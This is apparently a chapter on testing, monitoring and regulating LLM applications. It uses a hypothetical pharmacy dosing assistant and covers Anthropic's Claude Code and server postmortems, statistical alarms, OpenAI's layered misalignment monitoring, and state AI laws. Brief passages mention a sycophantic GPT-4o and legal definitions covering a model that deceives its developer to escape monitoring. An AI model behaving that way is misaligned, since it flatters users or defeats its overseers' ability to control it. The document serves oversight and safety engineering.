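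The alias prevents an outage when a snapshot retires, and the new model may be safer. The pharmacy can get both benefits by proposing each new snapshot as its own change and testing it first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using pinned versions where providers offer them and rerunning the evaluations after any model update, however minor. Static analysis can help with an extra rule that rejects any model name that isn't on a list of snapshots the pharmacy has evaluated. The rule needs a list because an alias can look exactly like a snapshot name.

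### Claude Code in March and April 2026

An AI application can get worse without any change to the model's weights. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become worse at programming. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Companies that used the models through the API were not affected.

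On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought so long that the screen appeared frozen. Internal evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, with much shorter delays on most tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told users the change also responded to complaints about how many tokens each task used. A message in the product explained the new default, and Anthropic later made the setting easier to find, but most users left it at medium. On April 7, after more complaints, the company reversed the change and called it the wrong trade-off.

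The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit. It also caches the conversation to avoid reprocessing it on every turn, but the cache expires when the user is away. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour, so there would be less to reprocess. Instead, the code deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.

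The model kept working while losing track of its reasons. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The constant deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

This bug got past multiple human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and employees' own use of the product. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) had introduced a reviewer that sends a team of agents to examine each change. The company was already using it on nearly all its own code. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One affected message queues on internal servers. The other changed how reasoning appeared on screen, which also hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took over a week to find the cause and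 fixed the bug on April 10.

The last change was a sentence in the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so when Anthropic released the model on April 16, the prompt told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final replies, unless a task required more detail. Weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed individual lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20 and concluded that it had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

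The three changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and its evaluations didn't reproduce the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo, who found that Claude had shifted from researching code first toward editing it first. The symptoms closely fit the three causes, although the postmortem doesn't confirm all of her claims.

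### From worse code to unsafe answers

Anthropic described a loss of quality, and its postmortem gives no safety results for those weeks. The case therefore doesn't show that any safety property failed. It does show that each of these changes can reach customers unnoticed, and each could affect the pharmacy's dose rule:

- At lower effort, the assistant might no longer notice that a label belongs to another product. A safety evaluation at high effort wouldn't reveal this.
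- If the assistant noticed the wrong label in its first reply and then lost that reasoning, it might quote the label two messages later.
- A 100-word limit might push out the warning about other medicines that contain paracetamol.

Claude Code's users could often see that its work was bad and complained loudly, but the three changes still lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. Customers have much less reason to complain about an overdose recommendation that looks plausible, just as many people liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. If a similar change made the assistant overstate the dose in answers to 1 of every 1,000 dosing questions, about 50 customers would get a dangerous reply in 15 days and about 110 in 34 days.

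### How much of this was ordinary software error?

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) concluded that the fault lay in the harness, the software that surrounds the models, and not in the models. This is clearly true of the deleted reasoning. Engineers could have written a conventional test that simulates an hour's pause, sends several messages, and checks that later requests still contain the reasoning produced since the pause. The test would have an exact correct answer, so no one would need to judge the model's replies.

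A better reviewer might also have caught the mistake. Anthropic later gave its review tool the faulty change again, and Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, while Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic then let the tool read additional repositories. The result is encouraging, but it covers one bug that the company already knew about, and Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after that bug did. The postmortem also doesn't report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raised.

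Using a different company's model as a second reviewer may also help. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's account, reports 51 cases in which another model reviewed a change after Claude had. In 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug, including a refund that the software counted twice after a timeout. These numbers are rough because the 51 reviews included repeated rounds on the same changes, one large change accounted for 12 of the 29 cases, and some of the bugs may have appeared between the two reviews. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

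This explanation fits the other two changes less well. The lower effort setting worked as coded, but Anthropic, which had measured the loss of intelligence, misjudged how much users would mind. The word limit contained no coding error for reviewers to find, and engineers learned its effect only by running the model.

A simple coding error deleted the model's reasoning, but the model kept producing fluent work, so the decline was diffuse and took much longer to recognize. Ordinary software that loses data it needs often crashes or reports an error, and someone gets an alert.

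### Tests of relations between answers

Engineers can adapt several of their methods to a model. One, metamorphic testing, reduces the need for an oracle by checking whether answers relate to each other as they should. A programmer who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 to 100 digits can still check that a program gives the same result for sin(x) and sin(π − x). If the results differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

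The pharmacy could use relations like these:

| Change to the input | Required effect on the reply |
|---|---|
| The customer says that she is a nurse | The stated maximum stays the same |
| The customer misspells the product's name | The stated maximum stays the same |
| The label's maximum changes from 8 tablets to 6 | The stated maximum changes to 6 |
| Another product's label replaces the right one | The assistant points out the mismatch instead of stating a dose |

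*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends a similar method for finding bias, using pairs of prompts that differ only in a patient's age, gender or ethnicity. For the pharmacy, a pharmacist would have to approve each relation, because a different age can justify a different dose.

A model can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. An assistant that always added two tablets to the label's maximum would pass the nurse test every time. Marijan and Gotlieb also warn that writing the transformations takes a lot of work when the range of inputs is large. They describe another approach, the pseudo-oracle, in which a second system answers the same questions and engineers investigate any disagreement. It fails when both systems make the same mistake, a problem researchers found in ordinary software in 1986.

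### Repeated runs with a tolerance

Because replies vary, a relation can also fail by chance, so engineers can run many questions and allow a certain number of failures. Suppose the pharmacy accepts that the assistant leaves out the advice to speak to a pharmacist in 2% of replies. After each change, the pharmacy asks the assistant 500 independent questions and blocks the change if 16 or more replies lack the advice.

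| True rate after the change | Expected failures in 500 replies | Chance that the test blocks the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | About 5% |
| 3% | 15 | About 43% |
| 4% | 20 | About 85% |

The first row gives the test's false-alarm rate, and the other two give its power. The test will probably block a change that doubles the failure rate, but it will often miss a smaller increase. If the pharmacy needs to catch smaller increases, it can include more questions in the test. For overdoses, it should accept no failures, though a test with no failures still supports only the upper bound from the rule of three.

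Chishti and colleagues put such limits in "production contracts", which a company writes for its own application. In one example, an update must pass more than 95% of database tests, produce valid formatting every time and cause no security violations. They tested the idea with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. The test revealed that one model wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, but it was far too small to measure a rare failure. They chose their thresholds by intuition and say that how to set them is an open question.

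An overall pass rate can also hide a serious decline in one area. Suppose 40 of the pharmacy's 1,000 test questions are about children's doses. A new model raises total correct answers from 950 to 960, but correct answers about children's doses fall from 38 to 24. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend grouping related tests and failing a version if any group scores below its threshold. Their software predicts which groups a change has damaged, so engineers can run those tests first. It beat random ordering, a weak baseline, on programming tasks, but they haven't tested it on medical questions.

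Testing groups separately produces more false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The pharmacy could retest a flagged group with new questions before blocking a release.

### Evaluating every prompt change

After the Claude Code failures, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each affected model for every system prompt change, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also said that more employees would use the exact public version, and that it would test changes that might reduce intelligence for longer and roll them out gradually.

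*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that by July, a designated code owner had to approve every change to the prompt. The team also kept different prompts for different models. Cat Wu, a member of the team, said they still didn't have "complete confidence" that an edit improves the product. The team does test its automated reviewer on the changes that caused past incidents and, according to paddo's summary of Anthropic's process, keeps a change to the reviewer only if the score improves.

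Running an evaluation after every edit is useful only if the evaluation includes enough tasks. Suppose a prompt change lowers the share of tasks an assistant solves from 70% to 67%. With a different set of 500 tasks for each prompt, a standard significance test would detect the drop only about one time in six. To detect it 80% of the time, engineers would need about 3,800 tasks for each prompt, though fewer may be enough if they test both prompts on the same tasks. "No regressions" therefore means little unless the report gives the smallest drop the evaluation could reliably detect.

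### A review record for the pharmacy

A standard code review approval doesn't show which safety claims the change affects. The pharmacy could keep a short record beside its code, with one row for each claim. The entries below are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Version tested | Owner | Change that voids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the right label, the assistant overstates the maximum in fewer than 1 in 95,000 dosing replies | 300,000 independent questions with no flagged overdose; the grader caught 95% of planted ones | Snapshot 2026-09-01, prompt 14, medium effort | Lead pharmacist | A new snapshot or alias, any prompt edit, new settings, new kinds of product |
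| The search returns the wrong label for fewer than 0.5% of questions | 4 errors in 2,000 questions | Search 3.2, labels of October 1 | Search engineer | A change to the search or a major label update |
| The output filter runs on every route to the model | A planted forbidden reply, blocked on all five routes | Application 8.1, filter 6 | Safety engineer | A new route, a filter update, new handling of timeouts |
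| No order's refunds exceed what the customer paid | A proof about the refund code | Application 8.1 | Payments engineer | A change to the refund code or order records |
| The provider serves the snapshot that the pharmacy tested | The model name returned with each reply and the provider's written statement | Snapshot 2026-09-01 | Supplier manager | An alias, a change of host, an unexplained change in test results |

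The last claim has the weakest evidence because the pharmacy has no complete chain of custody and must rely on the provider's word. The record should include this limitation.

The final column should cover every part of the application that can change its behavior. Muse and colleagues list the model, the system and user prompts, the sampling settings, the surrounding code, the external tools, and the steps that validate or filter text. Zhou adds the ranking of search results and major updates to the documents. A program can compare each diff with this column and block the change until the owner of every affected row supplies new evidence. The alias diff would void the first and last rows, but the proof about refunds would still hold. Editing one sentence of the prompt would void the first row, even with no change to the code.

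Zhou also recommends deciding in advance what happens after a bad result, since otherwise even a well-designed test may not influence a release. For the dose rule, the lead pharmacist might have the authority to stop a launch, and the engineer who wants to launch should not be able to overrule the pharmacist. Some events that void a claim, such as a silent update or a new kind of question from customers, never appear in a diff, so each row also needs an expiry date, after which its owner has to repeat the test.

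## Monitoring after release and the duty to report failures

To catch problems that never appear in a diff, the pharmacy's engineers have to watch the assistant's replies to real customers. They can do this in a loop:

1. Every day, they draw a random sample of conversations and save the prompt, label, settings and model name behind each reply.
2. They grade the replies with the grader that produced the forecast or the last good result.
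3. They compare the number of failures with the number that the forecast, or an earlier normal period, would lead them to expect.
4. If chance can't easily explain the difference, they read the failures and look for what changed.
5. They roll back, which means restoring the last version that worked, and add the failures to the tests for the next one.

The sample has to be random because complaints cover only the errors that customers notice. The grader has to stay the same because a stricter one would raise the error count even if the assistant hadn't changed.

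OpenAI followed a similar process in 2026 with a model trained for long-running tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures that pre-release evaluations had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations and improve the model. It began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control, then restored limited access.

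### Setting an alarm

Suppose the pharmacy grades 50,000 messages a day, about three-quarters of its traffic. It expects the assistant to promise a refund that the rules don't allow in 2 of every 100,000 replies. That makes 7 such promises among the 350,000 replies it grades in a week. If the failures are independent, the weekly count k follows a Poisson distribution:

Pr(k failures) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

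Here λ is the expected count. Adding up the probabilities for 13 or more failures gives the chance that an alarm set at 13 goes off.

| True failures per 100,000 replies | Expected in a week | Chance of an alarm that week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 7 | 2.7% |
| 4 (doubled) | 14 | 64% |
| 6 (tripled) | 21 | 97.5% |

The alarm would go off falsely about once every 37 weeks and would almost always detect a tripled rate within the first full week. If it were set at 11 instead, it would detect a doubled rate in 82% of weeks, but would also go off in one normal week in ten.

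These figures assume that each failure is a separate event. If customers tend to ask again and get the same false promise twice, failures come in pairs, and the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 13 rises to about 6.5%. Counting conversations instead of messages avoids this. Someone also has to remove replies that the grader wrongly marked as failures before counting, since one such error per 1,000 replies would add about 350 a week.

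A failure that is ten times as rare takes ten times as long to produce the same expected count. For the dose rule, the pharmacy's limit of 1 in 95,000 dosing replies allows about one overdose reply a month. An alarm set at four in a month would go off falsely about 2% of the time, but it would catch a tripled rate in only 39% of months. The pharmacy would wait two and a half months on average for the alarm, and by then about eight customers would have received an overdose recommendation. If the pharmacy already graded every dosing reply, it couldn't shorten the wait by grading more. When failures are this rare and serious, a pharmacist should investigate each confirmed case at once, and the statistical alarm should be kept for more common, milder faults.

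### Canary releases and rollback

A canary release is the first step of a staged rollout, which engineers extend only if nothing goes wrong. It limits how many people a bad version can reach but, like an A/B test, is usually too small to reveal rare failures. A 1% canary would handle about 660 of the pharmacy's messages a day. Engineers would quickly notice if the new version crashed or garbled one reply in 20, but even a tripled rate of false refund promises would produce only one every 25 days.

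Keeping the new version at a quarter of traffic for two weeks would supply about 230,000 replies. Engineers would expect about 5 false promises at the normal rate and 14 at the tripled rate, a large enough difference to tell the two rates apart most of the time. During those two weeks, however, a quarter of customers would be using a version nobody had finished checking.

Rolling back can take minutes if the old version is still available, but it doesn't withdraw advice that customers have already read. To find and warn the people who got a wrong dose, the pharmacy needs the saved conversations and some way to match them to orders.

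### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three overlapping bugs in the software and machines that ran Claude gave some users worse answers in August and September 2025.

One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. On August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more ordinary requests there. The bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have later ones go there too. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%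 on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so how often a customer was affected depended heavily on where it bought access to the same model.

The second bug was a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on August 25 to servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

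The remaining bug came from a compiler, the program that translates the serving code into instructions for the chip. Claude's token probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. The most likely token could then differ between steps, and it sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic had noticed this at temperature zero in December 2024 and added a workaround.

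In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k, a shortcut for quickly finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the outcome could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on.

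At the pharmacy, a fault like this could make a correct model give dangerous answers. Suppose the label allows 8 tablets and the model gives the token "8" a probability of 97%. If the software discards that token, the reply has to continue with another, such as "6" or "10", even though the weights still exactly match those of the evaluated model.

Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on September 4. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too. Anthropic released the routing fix on September 4. The fix reached the company's own platforms and Vertex AI by September 16 and was still being deployed to Bedrock when the company published its account.

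### Why the checks missed them

Before releasing a change widely, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers spot-check the change, and releases it to canary groups. The evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A programming agent that writes a syntax error may see the error message and fix the mistake, so the benchmark records a success, but an assistant that states a wrong dose gets no error message to prompt a correction.

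A fault that affects few requests also barely changes an average score. Suppose a model normally solves 70% of test tasks and a misrouted request has half that chance of success. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the score falls by less than 0.3 percentage points, which would take hundreds of thousands of tasks to detect reliably. With 16% misrouted, it falls by 5.6 points. Even the larger drop appears only if the evaluation's requests go through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic ran evaluations regularly, but not continuously on its production systems.

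The postmortem doesn't explain how each bug got past the canary groups, but two of its details suggest an answer. The compiler fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, which a small group may not have produced. The routing fault affected few requests until 24 days later, when a separate and apparently harmless change multiplied the number. A canary for the original change would have ended long before then.

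Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month. Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load balancing change.

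Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. The pharmacy would face the same conflict with messages about people's health. It could have a program grade the full sample and a pharmacist read only the flagged replies, with names removed, but then nobody would see the failures the program missed.

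Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It added tests for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on production systems. It also planned tools for investigating user reports without weakening users' privacy.

These repairs were sensible, but they didn't prevent a similar delay with Claude Code the following spring. The Claude Code faults were in the product, not the servers, so better server tests might not have caught them. A provider can improve its monitoring of one layer and still miss faults in another.

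### What providers look for in live traffic

Providers also watch for misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, and a further stage of automated investigation. People then respond, aiming to step in before an incident escalates. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has red teams attack it, and audits current internal traffic.

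The layers probably save computation the same way the cascades that guard Claude do. The system mainly monitors agents working inside OpenAI, so a pharmacy that rents a model can't assume that anyone is monitoring its assistant this way.

Some failures appear only in ordinary use, and no one has written a grader for them. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a method for finding them. A reasoning model reads real conversations and looks for subtle signs in people's reactions that a reply didn't help them, even when they didn't realize anything was wrong. This method could identify a customer who has to ask the same question three times. It is less suited to checking the dose rule, because a customer may be pleased with a wrong answer.

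### Who holds which evidence

No single company has all the evidence about a failure in the pharmacy's assistant.

| Evidence | Provider | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and internal test results | Yes | Only what the provider publishes |
| Changes to servers, filters and routing | Yes | Only what the provider announces |
| Conversations from many applications | Yes, within its privacy rules | No |
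| Whether the search returned the right label | No | Yes |
| What the customer bought, and any complaint or injury | No | Yes |

The provider's advantage is volume. If it served 100 applications like the pharmacy's, it would handle as many dosing questions in a day as the pharmacy does in 100 days, so it could detect a tripled failure rate much sooner. But it would need to know what counts as a failure in each application. A reply that gives the maximum as 8 tablets, based on the label in the prompt, looks correct to the provider even if the customer bought a product with a maximum of 6.

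The pharmacy can recognize that failure, and it may hear from a customer who was hospitalized, but it can't tell whether the provider changed a filter that morning. To diagnose the problem together, the pharmacy and the provider need a shared record of the request's time, model name and identifier. The pharmacy should arrange this before an incident and ask for a named contact at the provider. Otherwise its report may get lost among feedback from millions of other users, as the early complaints about Claude did.

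### What the laws require

According to Abraham and Bucknall's summary, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires documentation, transparency and monitoring after release for general-purpose models and models that pose a systemic risk. A 2025 code of practice adds detail on documenting models, monitoring them and reporting updates. The Act and the code both use terms such as "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining when a change requires disclosure or a new evaluation. A provider that compresses its cache could decide in good faith that the change is immaterial, even though such compression can remove most of a model's refusals.

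Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure or re-evaluation: a change in what the model can do, a drift in its behavior, or a change to one of the system's components. The component trigger would be the easiest to enforce because a provider knows when it has replaced a filter. The drift trigger would be harder to enforce because someone has to decide how much drift is too much and pay for enough tests to measure it.

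Three US states have passed laws on frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models. All three laws use the same core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Some of the dates below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the reporting deadlines come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

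| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Every year, from January 1, 2028 |

California's law also requires published safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. New York's law requires safety frameworks from large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the Illinois law as the first in the United States to require outside audits of large AI developers.

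The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The pharmacy has never trained a model with that much computation, so the Act doesn't cover it.

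**Documentation.** A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. The report gives the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The required contents don't include an identifier for the snapshot that the developer tested, so a company could comply fully without showing that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. From 2028, large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to report. The developer therefore makes that decision first.

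The 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and the state will publish only anonymized totals, starting by January 2029.

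**Audits.** The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Because the audit covers compliance, the auditor could find that the developer followed its framework and never measure how often the model gives a wrong answer.

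The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers injuries or deaths from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the law as enacted, contains the same thresholds. The model must also have helped create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

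Suppose an unannounced update made the pharmacy's assistant recommend overdoses of painkillers, and 60 customers were hospitalized. The number of injuries would meet this law's threshold, but the harm doesn't fit any of those descriptions, so the developer would probably have no duty to report it. Anthropic's 2025 server faults wouldn't have qualified either. These laws deal with disasters, so the pharmacy has to cover ordinary harm in its contract, for example by requiring the provider to announce server changes and report known faults within a day.

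### Voluntary commitments in the United States

The federal government has relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that centers on internal controls and independent audits and lets the industry keep regulating itself.

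The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies then agreed to, naming SpaceX in place of xAI. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

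The accord would bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them, and it covers Nvidia, which is best known for making chips. But the accord is voluntary, so companies can withdraw, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Individual companies have also made their own commitments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will track, investigate and disclose unexpected behavior in its models. OpenAI also published six reports on cases from the previous six months. Such reports can cover behavior far less serious than a legal "critical safety incident", which makes them more useful to a company choosing what to test. OpenAI decides which cases to publish, so a month with few reports could mean either that its models behaved well or that it chose to report less.
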